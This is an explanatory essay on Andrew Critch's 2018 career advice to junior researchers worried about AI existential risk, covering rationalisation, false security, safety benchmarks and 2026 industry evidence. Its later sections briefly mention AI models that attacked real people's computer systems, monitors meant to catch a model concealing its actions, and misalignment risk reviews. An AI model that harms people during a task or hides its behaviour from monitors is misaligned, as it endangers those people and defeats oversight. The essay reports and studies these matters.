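# Andrew Critch's 2018 career advice for junior researchers concerned about AI existential risk

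## What Critch wrote, and to whom

Rob Bensinger's *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018) is a short post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Andrew Critch, a mathematician working on the risks of advanced AI, wrote nearly all of the text in an email thread. He wanted to explain what he saw as a subtle problem with sending newcomers who worry about AI into work that makes AI more powerful. He asks people who give career advice to stop telling newcomers that they should "do AI" in order to be around to make it safe. He advises newcomers to learn first, in a good graduate school, and to contribute once they know enough.

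Critch uses a few terms without defining them. AI existential risk, or AI x-risk, is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more or work more cheaply. Safety research is meant to keep them from causing serious harm, including on the largest scale.

A commenter under the post pointed out that capabilities research and safety research overlap more than these definitions suggest. Making machine learning work with less data looks like capabilities research, and the commenter knew of no safety agenda that listed it, but a system that has to learn human values from examples would probably need it. If collecting the examples takes too long, developers who are racing each other may cut corners. The thread later discussed adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool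 a model. Some researchers suspected that a model's weakness to such inputs and its ordinary error rate have the same cause, in which case work on either problem would help with both. This overlap weakens Critch's argument only slightly, because he worries about researchers who have never checked whether their work helps with safety, and someone working on data-efficient learning can make that check as well as anyone else.

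### Critch, Bensinger and the email

By the spring of 2018 Critch had ties to several Berkeley organisations concerned with AI x-risk. He finished a doctorate in mathematics at UC Berkeley in 2013 and later became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He then took leave to help launch two other organisations, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley. Seven weeks before the post appeared, MIRI reported in its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) that Critch had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist and would keep advising MIRI.

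The other was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Critch created in 2017 and ran as executive director. In its *March 2017* grant report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2017) described it as a source of administrative, technical and expert help for researchers working on existential risk. BERI was independent of any university so that it could serve several groups and move faster than a university would allow. Critch had asked for $50,000, and the fund paid $14,838. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the investor Jaan Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, and in February or March 2018 BERI granted $100,000 to develop a new version of LessWrong. An organisation that Critch ran had therefore helped to pay for the site where his email appeared a few months later, which suggests how few people and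 institutions made up the field.

Bensinger had joined MIRI in 2013 and worked on communications there, according to MIRI's *Rob Bensinger* page. Nothing in the post indicates that it was MIRI's official advice. On his LessWrong profile, Bensinger notes that his posts give his own views, not necessarily his employer's, unless he indicates otherwise. He introduced the email as Critch explaining his own view, shared it with Critch's permission, and added a line at the end to mark where Critch's words stopped.

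GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the post to 12 May 2018 and lists it as a four-minute read. LessWrong's moderators later curated it, which means they selected it for a wider readership. The curation notice praised the post for offering concrete help to people who give advice and for pointing out an easy mistake in reasoning. Both reasons concern the warning to advisers. The notice did not mention the steps for newcomers, which take up roughly the last third of the text and are what someone choosing a career would most likely look for.

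The advice began as an email, which also explains the kind of evidence Critch offers. He reports conversations with climate scientists and political scientists he has known, and draws lessons from them about AI. He cites no studies or statistics.

### What a newcomer faced in 2018

There were few jobs in AI safety to apply for. In December 2017, MIRI told its donors that it planned to double its research team over the following two years. Even so, hires were rare enough that two new full-time researchers led the list of major announcements in its summer update (MIRI 2018). One of them, Buck Shlegeris, had been a software engineer at PayPal and the first employee of the start-up Triplebyte.

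The openings for people without a job in the field were short or small. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit Critch had co-founded, were running a free summer fellowship of less than three weeks. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), was offering independent researchers a total of $120,000 for promising projects. Bensinger (2018) reported in *MIRI's February 2018 Newsletter* that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, wanted research analysts to work on alignment, forecasting and strategy.

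The literature was also small. In the same month as Critch's post, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across many kinds of cognitive tasks. The review covered predictions, known problems, design ideas and public policy in about twenty pages.

Mainstream AI research offered far more places to study and work than AI safety did, so advisers often suggested that newcomers worried about existential risk build skills there and help with safety when the time came. This was reasonable advice for someone who had no safety job to apply for. Critch agreed with part of it and objected to the rest.

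### The argument in order

Critch begins by saying that he is "fairly concerned" about the practice of telling people who care about AI safety to go into capabilities research. In the same sentence, he makes an exception for very junior people who are using general AI research to improve their skills until they can contribute to safety.

He then sets aside two fears that a reader might expect him to have:

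- that newcomers will advance AI capabilities in a way that makes the future marginally worse;
- that they will join a company hoping to change its culture, fail, and end up discouraged.

Critch says only that neither fear is his reason, not that either is mistaken. The usual replies to those fears therefore don't answer him. One junior researcher may hardly speed up AI at all, and idealists inside companies may cope better than outsiders expect, but Critch could accept both points without weakening his argument.

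Critch fears that newcomers will feel pressure to pretend that their work is relevant to safety, and that the presence of so many concerned people will create a false sense of security. He writes that he has seen this among people worried about climate change and nuclear war. Some tied their research to these concerns but could not explain the connection when he asked. Others had worked out how their results might help, and he thinks much better of them. He is also happy for society to fund obscure research that will probably never help with either problem, as long as everyone calls it intellectual freedom rather than climate change prevention.

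Critch then writes the word "Important" and explains that everything so far in the email has been "advice about what advice to give". He keeps it separate because giving advice often creates social pressure, which tempts people to rationalise, or justify work they have already chosen without checking whether the justification is true. His message to the person who is worried about AI and considering a research career is different: "I do not wish to discourage you from going into AI capabilities research." He then gives a two-step plan, which is to learn first and shift towards useful results later.

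### Why the warning and the plan agree

Critch objects to a reason advisers give for taking jobs in capabilities research, but he doesn't rule out taking those jobs. A quick reader could miss this distinction and think he first warns people against capabilities research and then encourages them to do it.

Two hypothetical students join the same laboratory to make image classifiers more accurate. An adviser has told one of them that the field will be safer for having her in it, so when a friend asks how her work helps with safety, she will be tempted to come up with an answer, and she may eventually believe it. The other student joined to learn how these systems work, because she thinks she will need to know that before she can do anything about safety. If the friend asks her, she can say that the classifiers don't help and that she is still learning. Their work has the same effect on AI capabilities,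 but only the first student adds to the false impression that someone is taking care of safety.

This is also why Critch addresses advisers and newcomers separately. Newcomers making their own decision can at least examine their reasons, but advisers who repeat a slogan to everyone who asks can't control what each listener will use it to justify.

Critch's exception covers very junior researchers, and his plan starts with graduate school. He gives general permission to an experienced engineer who worries about AI and has an offer from an AI company, but his plan does not suit her. His email implies that she could take the job for the salary, out of interest, or to learn, as long as she did not describe it as safety work, though he does not draw this conclusion himself.

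### What Critch did not write

A warning about burnout is one of a few ideas that readers could easily but wrongly attribute to the post. Critch does not discuss burnout there, and the closest he comes is the fear of discouragement, which he raises only to set it aside. The warning comes from Raemon's *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* (2018), a LessWrong writer's account of several conversations with Critch, published more than two months earlier. The confusion is understandable because a long stretch of Raemon's text paraphrases Critch in the first person, so that "I" means Critch. But the closing note, which describes the years ahead as "a marathon, not a sprint", begins with a line saying that Raemon is speaking again, and it draws on Raemon's own three years of growing misery over the state of the world.

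In the email, Critch recommends graduate school for what newcomers can learn there rather than for the degree. He tells them to get into a good school and concentrate on whatever will help them personally to understand safety better, and he does not mention what a doctorate is worth to an employer. He gives similar advice in an earlier essay, *Deliberate Grad School*, where he concedes to sceptical friends that graduate school will not by itself make anyone do good for the world, and recommends it to self-driven people who will use the time to acquire skills and connections on purpose. Critch saw some value in connections and credentials as well as learning. In Raemon's paraphrase, he complains that urgent work is waiting because nobody else has the skills, credentials and network to do it. But the advice in the email does not depend on credentials, and a newcomer who could learn the same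 things another way could skip graduate school and lose little of what he was recommending.

Critch says nothing about how difficult a beginner's problems should be, so it is also a misreading to take "don't worry about contributing yet" as "stay away from hard problems". He titles his first step "Learn by doing", and he expects beginners to produce things along the way, some of them of little value to anyone else. A first-year student could spend months on one of the hardest open questions in AI safety and still be following his advice, if she chose it because the attempt would teach her something she needed to know. He asks her not to tell herself or other people that the field needs the result.

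## Advising others: why Critch opposed "do AI so you are around to make it safe"

The slogan that Critch wants advisers to drop is "do AI yourself, so you're around to help make it safe". In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, his reasoning has five steps:

1. People who worry about AI join a laboratory or company because they care about the danger.
2. They feel pressure to describe their work as relevant to safety.
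3. They rationalise what they are doing.
4. Departments and companies fill with people who have done the same.
5. Observers see all these concerned people and feel secure, although little relevant work is going on.

This can happen without anyone lying. An engineer who makes training cheaper can sincerely believe that her work will somehow help with safety, and her manager can sincerely tell a journalist that the whole team cares about safety. Critch also expects damage inside the organisation. He fears a research culture in which people voice concern about safety but don't prioritise safety research. That could be hard to undo, because new recruits learn from their colleagues what taking safety seriously looks like.

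Critch attributes the false security to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. This may explain why colleagues relax around each other, but it doesn't fit outsiders well. A legislator who hears that a company employs hundreds of worried people infers, perhaps wrongly, what those people do there. Critch's argument works just as well with this simpler explanation.

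Critch says that standing nearby, his phrase for being a good person close to the development of dangerous technology, doesn't help "unless you're doing technical safety research". Taken literally, this exception is too narrow. A security engineer who keeps thieves from copying a model does no technical safety research, but she can say exactly what harm she prevents. Critch's own examples include political scientists whose work he respects, so he probably cares more about whether people can explain their effect than whether their work is technical.

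### The claim about races

Critch also argues that working on AI to be around to make it safe worsens races between AI developers, even if the people doing it aren't deceiving themselves. People who believe their presence makes AI safer have a reason to start a new developer wherever they live, so they can be around for its work too. Each new competitor pressures the others to move faster and take fewer precautions.

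Critch gives this claim one sentence and no examples. It holds only if a new developer adds more danger by increasing competition than it removes by being careful. A founder could answer that a careful, leading company can show the rest of the industry good practice, or that someone less careful would otherwise take its place. Critch doesn't address either argument. The claim matters most for advisers who talk to founders and funders, since a junior employee rarely decides whether a new company exists.

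### A question advisers can ask

Critch formed his view of climate and nuclear researchers mostly by asking them how their work was likely to have an impact. Some environmentalists told themselves that they were working on climate change by studying the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree species, in an ecosystem unlike the ones that matter. They either said their work seemed relevant somehow or answered that X might help Y, which might help Z. Some added that defending the relevance of their work was not their job. He contrasts them with climate scientists who had estimated their own chances of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air.

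His nuclear examples follow the same pattern. Some political scientists who worried about nuclear war were extending an edge case of a voting theorem, and admitted they never expected anyone to use the result. Others started from a geopolitical outcome they wanted and worked backward through what would have to happen first.

An adviser can ask the same question of anyone who describes a job as safety work: how would this work have an impact? A good answer explains, step by step, how the work would reduce a danger, or gives a Fermi estimate, a rough figure made by multiplying a few guesses. "It wouldn't, I'm here to learn" is also a good answer, because it doesn't mislead anyone.

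In an invented example, an engineer wants to build a monitor that detects when an AI model is concealing what it is doing. She guesses that she has a 20% chance of getting it to work within two years, that there is a 25% chance her company would then use it, and that it would then have a 10% chance of catching a serious failure that every other check had missed. Multiplying the three gives 0.5%, or 1 in 200. That figure isn't trustworthy, but her adviser can now dispute each guess behind it. If the company already runs several similar monitors, the last guess might fall from 10% to 1%, and the result to 1 in 2,000. If she doesn't know whether the company would use the monitor, then before spending two years on it she can ask the people who would have to run it.

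The same engineer could make an estimate for a job speeding up model training, which she would take to be around when it matters. She would estimate how often she would be consulted on decisions that affect safety, how often her opinion would change them, and how much harm the faster training would do in the meantime. An honest estimate might favour the job, so Critch's method leaves room for exceptions to his flat claim that standing nearby doesn't help.

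Fermi estimates are also easy to skew. If the engineer had already accepted the job and assigned 50% to each of the three steps for the monitor, she would get 12.5%, which is 25 times her original answer. Advisers should therefore ask the question before she decides, and also ask what discovery would make her give up the project. The question also doesn't suit some work. Exploratory research often proves useful in ways nobody could have predicted, and some good researchers explain themselves poorly. Critch's tolerance for research labelled as intellectual freedom covers this work too.

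### Choosing capabilities that favour safe systems

The commenter who cited data-efficient learning as an overlap between capabilities and safety research also proposed a way to use that overlap. In the commenter's view, most safety researchers either built prototypes of safe systems with existing techniques, which they would have to discard as AI advanced, or looked for flaws, which were specific to particular systems. The commenter compared the second kind of work to the industry that deals with security holes specific to the C programming language. The commenter wanted researchers to look for capabilities needed for safe AI but not for unsafe AI. They would list the approaches that might replace deep learning, score each on criteria such as interpretability and resistance to adversarial examples, and campaign for the one that scored highest.

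Another commenter replied that the table would mostly contain "no" or "maybe if we did more research". Safety researchers, the commenter said, were still looking for a competitive approach that could meet even one of the criteria, so they had nothing yet to campaign for. The proposer answered that nobody had put even a blog post's worth of effort into the idea, and guessed that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, might resist adversarial examples better than neural networks. Wei Dai then found a paper reporting that random forests were extremely easy to fool.

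Participants also discussed how closely robustness to adversarial examples is tied to accuracy. One cited a proof about an artificial dataset of points on spheres in *d*-dimensional space. Any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the points can be fooled by changes proportional to 1/√*d*, which is tiny when *d* is large. The proposer countered by comparing the errors to red dots on a white sheet. Many small dots and a few large ones can cover the same area, but a random white point will usually be closer to a red one when the dots are small and scattered. A model's error rate alone might therefore not determine how easy it is to fool.

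The proposal shows how capabilities research could pass Critch's test. It also makes rationalisation unusually easy, since almost anyone can say that safe AI will need their favourite capability. The proposer was more careful, and saw arguments on both sides even for data-efficient learning.

### Whether a larger field would make up for it

A different commenter accepted that most people rationalise but concluded that the field should grow anyway. The commenter applied the 80/20 rule twice: if 20% of the people in a field make 80% of the important advances, and 20% of those people make 80% of *their* advances, then 4% of the people make 64% of the advances. The commenter took this 4% to be the people who choose their work strategically, such as those who have made a Fermi estimate. On this view, trying to admit only strategic people would lose the other 36% of advances, and telling people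 to wait for ten years might shrink the field.

The percentages are assumptions, and so is the link between being strategic and being productive. Talent or luck might matter more. But the conclusion still holds with fairly unfavorable numbers. If 100 people make 100 units of progress, the four strategic people make 16 units each and the other 96 make about 0.4 each. If a slogan then attracts another 100 people and only one of them is strategic, the newcomers still add about 53 units.

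Critch would object that the model leaves out harm. If each of the 99 unreflective newcomers did slightly more than half a unit of harm, by making outsiders think that someone had the problem under control, the whole gain would disappear. That harm is only about a thirtieth of what one strategic researcher contributes, so the choice depends on an effect that nobody has measured. An alignment newsletter summarised the post in May 2018, but its writer felt unqualified to judge how strong the effect was and recommended only that readers be aware of it.

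An adviser can also heed Critch's warning while growing the field, by encouraging many people to study machine learning without telling them that their presence will make AI safer.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

Critch predicted that people would present work as relevant to safety when it wasn't. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines a related problem in the tests researchers use to demonstrate progress. It defines safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

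They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and extracted the single underlying dimension along which the models differed most. It explained 70.8% of the variation and gave each model one capabilities score. The researchers then checked how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. A higher safety score always means a safer model in these results:

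| Benchmark | What a high score shows | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering in ways that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
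| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call it safety progress without doing any safety research. But some dangers grew as models improved, so work on those is easier to distinguish from capabilities research than the 2018 commenter suggested. Results also differed by type of adversarial example. Among 63 image models trained to resist attack, ordinary accuracy correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on naturally confusing images, but at −41.8% with resistance to deliberately calculated changes. At least for those models, the proposer was right to doubt that lower error would also make them robust.

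Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing: company public relations, researchers describing their work in ways that please grant-makers, and "safety by association", in which work counts as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. The last comes very close to Critch's fear, because people rely on the researchers' reputation instead of an explanation of what the work does. It also complicates his exception for technical safety research, since an adviser can't tell from the label alone who qualifies. But Ren and colleagues measured only the correlations. The three causes are their interpretation, and a high correlation doesn't show that the person who reported a score was fooling anyone, including themselves.

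Later studies further weaken the assumption that more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on safety. Results for sycophancy are less consistent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini model was more sycophantic than the smaller one in generation 2.5 but slightly less so in generation 3.0.

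Safety benchmarks can also mislead for reasons unrelated to capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. On one test, a model that answered "unsafe" to every question would have outscored five of the 21 real models. Three of the tests ranked the same 18 models differently. An adviser who hears that someone's work raises a safety score should ask which test the score comes from, and whether a larger model would have raised it anyway.

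### Safety work inside AI companies in 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before the AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signatories make a charge much like Critch's. They accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and say it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the center pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. The signatories include the president of MIRI and the executive director of CHAI, both organisations where Critch had worked.

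The charge combines the false-security argument with the race claim, and the mention of employees suggests how a reputation for safety could draw in the newcomers Critch worried about. But it is an accusation about a company's leadership and is little evidence of what its staff do. It is also not fully independent of the benchmark study, because Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, came up with the idea for *Safetywashing*. The statement also partly contradicts Critch's prediction, because at least the people who signed it do not feel secure. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

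METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. A reader who saw only the low rating might credit the safety staff for it, which is close to the mistake Critch described. The reviewers, who worked only from the company's internal report, also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much more access to private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that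 the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Other evidence shows concerned staff doing work that passes Critch's test. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team investigates why models misbehave, including cases in which they attacked real people's computer systems. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on the team's tools for turning a model's internal activity into text, though the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues describe choosing problems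 that must be solved for advanced AI to go well, much as Critch's better political scientists worked backward from an outcome.

These are the teams' own accounts, but they name specific problems and, in Anthropic's case, a tool in daily use. That is evidence against the suspicion that safety departments are only for show. It is much weaker evidence against Critch's view, because he exempted technical safety researchers from the start. His prediction concerns engineers who make models more capable and tell their friends they are there for safety, and neither team's account covers them.

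Company-level evidence can't reveal her motives either. A company can break a pledge while most of its staff do honest safety work, and someone who only wanted an interesting job can build a useful monitor. To test Critch's prediction directly, someone would have to ask new employees how they expect their work to reduce AI x-risk, then compare their answers with what they had done two years later. If most had followed the path they described, or had stopped claiming that their work would reduce x-risk, Critch would have been too pessimistic.

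## Learning first, and judging when to start contributing

Under Critch's two-step plan, a newcomer moves from learning to contributing by changing how she chooses her work. In Step 1, she picks projects because they fill gaps in her own understanding of AI safety, and says so if anyone asks. In Step 2, she picks them for their value to other people. Critch wants her to wait until Step 2 to think about the social impact of her results.

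Critch calls learning "consume mode" and contributing "produce mode." The mode depends on the researcher's aim, so a student who writes code, runs experiments and publishes papers is still in consume mode if she does it to learn. The change is gradual. Critch writes of shifting "somewhat" from learning to contributing, and a researcher in Step 2 keeps learning.

Critch separates what a student needs to learn from what the field needs because the two "might be pretty different". The field needs new results, while a beginner mostly needs to learn things that many people already know, such as why a training run fails or how to tell a real effect from noise. Repeating a known result is hard to present as a contribution, so if she tries to make every project meet both needs, she will either skip the basics or present the repeated result as a contribution anyway and begin to rationalise.

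Taking on a project in order to learn has another advantage, which Critch doesn't mention, in that the reason doesn't last indefinitely. After a few months, a student who wanted to find out how a training method fails will either know or not, and either way she has to decide again whether to continue. If her reason is that the project might help with safety, she can keep using it for a whole career, because almost nothing could disprove it.

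### One student and two projects

Suppose a first-year doctoral student in a computer vision lab has already written a master's thesis on image classifiers. She can spend the next six months making classifiers more accurate on blurred photographs, a project that her supervisor likes and that will probably lead to a paper. Or she can re-implement a published method that trains an AI agent from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better, though this would produce nothing new.

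| Project | Rationalised safety benefit | Honest learning reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | Future AI systems will have to see reliably, so this makes them safer | I would get more practice at experiments I can already run |
| Re-implementation | An independent check might expose a flaw in a method that future systems rely on | I have read that agents trained this way learn to fool their judges, and I can't tell whether to believe it |

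The two safety benefits sound about equally good, so she will probably take the project that comes with a paper. But the learning reasons clearly favour the re-implementation. A classmate who had never run a large experiment could reasonably choose the photographs.

Giving the honest reason also lets her stop as soon as she has seen whether the agent fools its judges, even if she has built only half of the method, whereas someone who had promised the field an independent check would have to finish it. At Step 2 she has to assess both projects again, because learning a lot from the re-implementation is no evidence that anyone else needs it. Critch's rule still allows her to work on the photographs if she needs a paper to keep her funding, as long as she gives the funding as her reason.

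### Using graduate school on purpose

For more on how to use a university, Critch's email refers readers to a page called "Leveraging Academia". He had already given practical advice in *Deliberate Grad School*, which CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, publicised in 2015 as a set of eight tips:

1. Find a flexible programme. Critch suggests mathematics, statistics, philosophy or theoretical computer science, because laboratory work in biology or chemistry takes time however clever the student is.
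2. Learn about important topics. A student who can't write a thesis on one can choose a related popular topic and study the rest in her spare time.
3. Teach undergraduates. Friends already like the speaker and a calculus class may not, so teaching is good practice for presenting unfamiliar arguments about AI.
4. Use the freedom to accomplish something. Critch co-founded CFAR during his doctorate.
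5. Organise a seminar for other students, as practice for running conferences.
6. Hear experts in other fields. As a mathematics student, Critch went to talks on neuroscience and cognitive science.
7. Learn how productive researchers work. His adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, taught him to pass drafts quickly back and forth with a co-author instead of agonising over each revision.
8. Remember that leaving academia is an option. Critch turned down his first-choice postdoctoral job to trade stocks, and later thought he might have done more valuable work as a student if he had decided this in advance.

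The last tip is the most relevant to Step 1, because a student who wants postdoctoral offers has to work on whatever is fashionable, which may have little to do with what she needs to understand.

Nearly all the tips assume free time. One commenter on *Deliberate Grad School* had never seen a student in a rigorous programme who had plenty of free time and passed the qualifying exams, which doctoral students must pass to continue, without a great deal of study. A Stanford student replied that people there studied for two weeks at most. Another commenter recalled that computer science students at the University of Buffalo sat seven exams, two of them 24 hours long. They also took four classes a semester and taught for the first two years. Few began research before the third year, and the average doctorate took eight years. The first commenter's explanation was that prestigious universities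 can afford easy exams, while poorer ones use hard exams to reduce the number of students they must support.

These are a few people's memories, but they suggest free time depends at least as much on the department as on the subject. An applicant can ask current students how long they studied for the exams, how many terms they have to teach, and when they started research. She should also ask who would supervise the topics she cares about. The Buffalo commenter did some independent research and had to throw it all out because no professor was interested enough to advise it.

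In *Interested in AI Alignment?*, Critch once promised to find a supportive adviser for anyone who got into certain Berkeley programmes, and said he was relying on the university's admissions process to screen for promising researchers. So for at least some readers, a "good" school also meant access to people who would otherwise have had no time for them.

### Does consuming teach people to produce?

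One commenter agreed with Critch that early skills matter more than early results, but objected to "consume mode". The commenter had known people who absorbed a lot of material as students and then got completely lost when they had to find a problem nobody had written about. Someone who mostly consumes gets no practice at research and never finds out whether it suits them.

Critch had partly allowed for this by telling beginners to learn by doing. *From math grad school to AI alignment*, his advice to mathematics students, involves even less passive study. He tells them to read an article and a book on the basic arguments, then read three to ten technical papers, and then develop their technical writing. They can publish "something (anything)" at a leading AI conference or work out their own ideas for controlling superintelligent AI. The people the commenter described weren't following this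 plan, although a phrase like "consume mode" could easily encourage the same mistake.

The objection is still partly right. To find a good research problem, a person has to guess what other researchers don't know and would like to know. A student who judges projects only by the gaps in her own knowledge gets no practice at this, and re-implementing ten papers may teach her only how to re-implement papers. She could spend some of Step 1 on small attempts at original work, call them practice, and show them to people who will criticise them. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, includes a suitable exercise, which is to spend about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. Rogers-Smith cares more about whether the work feels enjoyable and productive than about the result.

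Other advisers also favoured starting early. A software developer who commented on *Taking AI Risk Seriously* feared spending years on reading lists. Matthew Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, replied that it is often better to find an interesting open problem and learn the tools it requires than to build a general toolkit first. *AGI safety career advice* similarly states that physicists and mathematicians often overestimate how much theory they need. According to the guide, first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin deep learning research, and coding skill matters much more.

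### Knowing when to switch

In the guide, Rogers-Smith also worries about people who build skills for a couple of years and then never move to the most valuable alignment work they could do, because it is easy to believe that their current work is helping. Rogers-Smith warns that this can happen even at laboratories that claim to focus on safety.

Critch's insistence on honest reasons prevents only part of this. An engineer can truthfully say every year for ten years that she is still learning. Meanwhile, her salary rises and her colleagues become her friends, which makes leaving harder. Critch tells her to begin Step 2 once she has "learned enough", but his email contains no test for that and no deadline.

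He comes closest to a test in his post for mathematicians. If a student's technical writing impresses people at CHAI, MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Critch writes, it is a good time to ask for a visit. Other people's reactions are harder to rationalise than one's own sense of progress, but researchers at well-known groups may be too busy to read a stranger's work. The following signs of readiness are the author's suggestions, not Critch's:

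- She can describe an open problem and the main attempts to solve it, and someone who works on it accepts her description.
- Researchers have started arguing with her ideas instead of sending her papers that already contain them.
- A stranger has used her code, data or results.
- Her last two projects taught her much less than she expected.
- She can name a person who would use the result of her next project, and that person agrees.

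No single sign is conclusive. Learning less than expected, for example, may only mean that she chose her projects badly. But if several signs apply, she can try one project chosen for its value to others. She can also guard against drifting by writing down what she wants to learn when she takes a job, and arranging to review the list a year later with someone outside the company.

The threshold depends on the role. A research lead chooses a direction and supervises others, while a contributor carries out projects that someone else has chosen. As a rough test for research engineers, Rogers-Smith quotes DeepMind's statement that it would probably interview anyone with matching interests who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Passing this test suggests that someone may be ready to join a team, but it is little evidence that they could decide what the team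 should work on. A future research lead may therefore need a longer Step 1.

### Scoring what a field teaches

Two years after the email, Critch put numbers on the difference between learning and contributing. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), scored ten areas of research for how much contributions to them help to prevent an AI catastrophe, and separately for how much they teach people about the problem. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Seven of the ten areas show the range:

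| Research area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | 2/10 | 6/10 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6/10 | 7/10 |
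| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | Making AI systems and their developers answerable | 8/10 | 3/10 |

Across all ten areas, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1, so Critch's rating of how good a field is to study barely predicts his rating of how good it is to contribute to. He considers agent foundations the most useful area for questioning faulty assumptions about safety, but advertisers could use a better theory of human decisions to control public opinion. Researchers who train several agents together see how hard it is to make them behave well, but companies would mostly use advances in that area to deploy fleets of interacting machines.

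A student who combined these scores with the 2018 plan might start in agent foundations and later move to interpretability or accountability. But Critch scored each area for readers in general, and in Step 1 she has to ask what she herself lacks. A trained decision theorist would probably learn less from agent foundations than the score suggests. Changing fields also takes time, so a student who doubts she would ever switch could begin in interpretability, human-robot interaction or computational social choice, which all score at least 6 on both measures.

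The 2020 post also makes Step 2 harder to judge. Critch argues that progress in alignment, as researchers then defined it, lets companies deploy powerful AI sooner and leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. He concludes that the value of such research for existential safety is still mainly educational, a view he expected to be unpopular. If he is right, a researcher could complete Step 1, join an alignment team, impress her colleagues and still do little to reduce the danger. He had set an easier standard in the 2018 email, which described Step 2 as making contributions "that others might find insightful".

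### Savings, pace and burnout

Graduate school takes years, but a few months before the email Critch had given much more urgent advice. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, Raemon recounts asking Critch what people who wanted to donate to AI safety should do. Critch answered, roughly, that anyone with three years of savings should quit their job, study the AI landscape full-time, figure out what to do, and do it.

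Raemon thought this sounded extreme and listed several caveats. The savings should be enough to live on comfortably for three years. The study itself should take about six months to two years, and the rest of the money is there so the person doesn't worry about running out. The advice suits people who can already direct their own study towards vague goals and who aren't in the middle of something comparably important. The aim is for them to understand what is happening in AI, whatever they then decide to do, so the advice isn't simply a faster version of the email's plan for future researchers.

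In Raemon's paraphrase, Critch also says that a four-hour block of thinking is more useful than scattered half hours, and that a whole week is more useful still. He suggests working up to the longer blocks, for instance by spending half an hour considering whether four hours on a question would be useful. Someone considering full-time study could use this method to find out how well she works alone before quitting her job.

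Raemon compared the years ahead to a marathon and advised covering as much distance as possible over a decade or two, rather than racing for six months and then collapsing. He accepted that a time for unsustainable effort might come, but thought in 2018 that it hadn't. A commenter wrote that, apart from long hours, people can burn out because their self-esteem depends on helping with AI risk, which makes them feel every failure personally. The commenter said that graduate students who are invested in being good at research burn out the same way, and recommended keeping friends outside the field.

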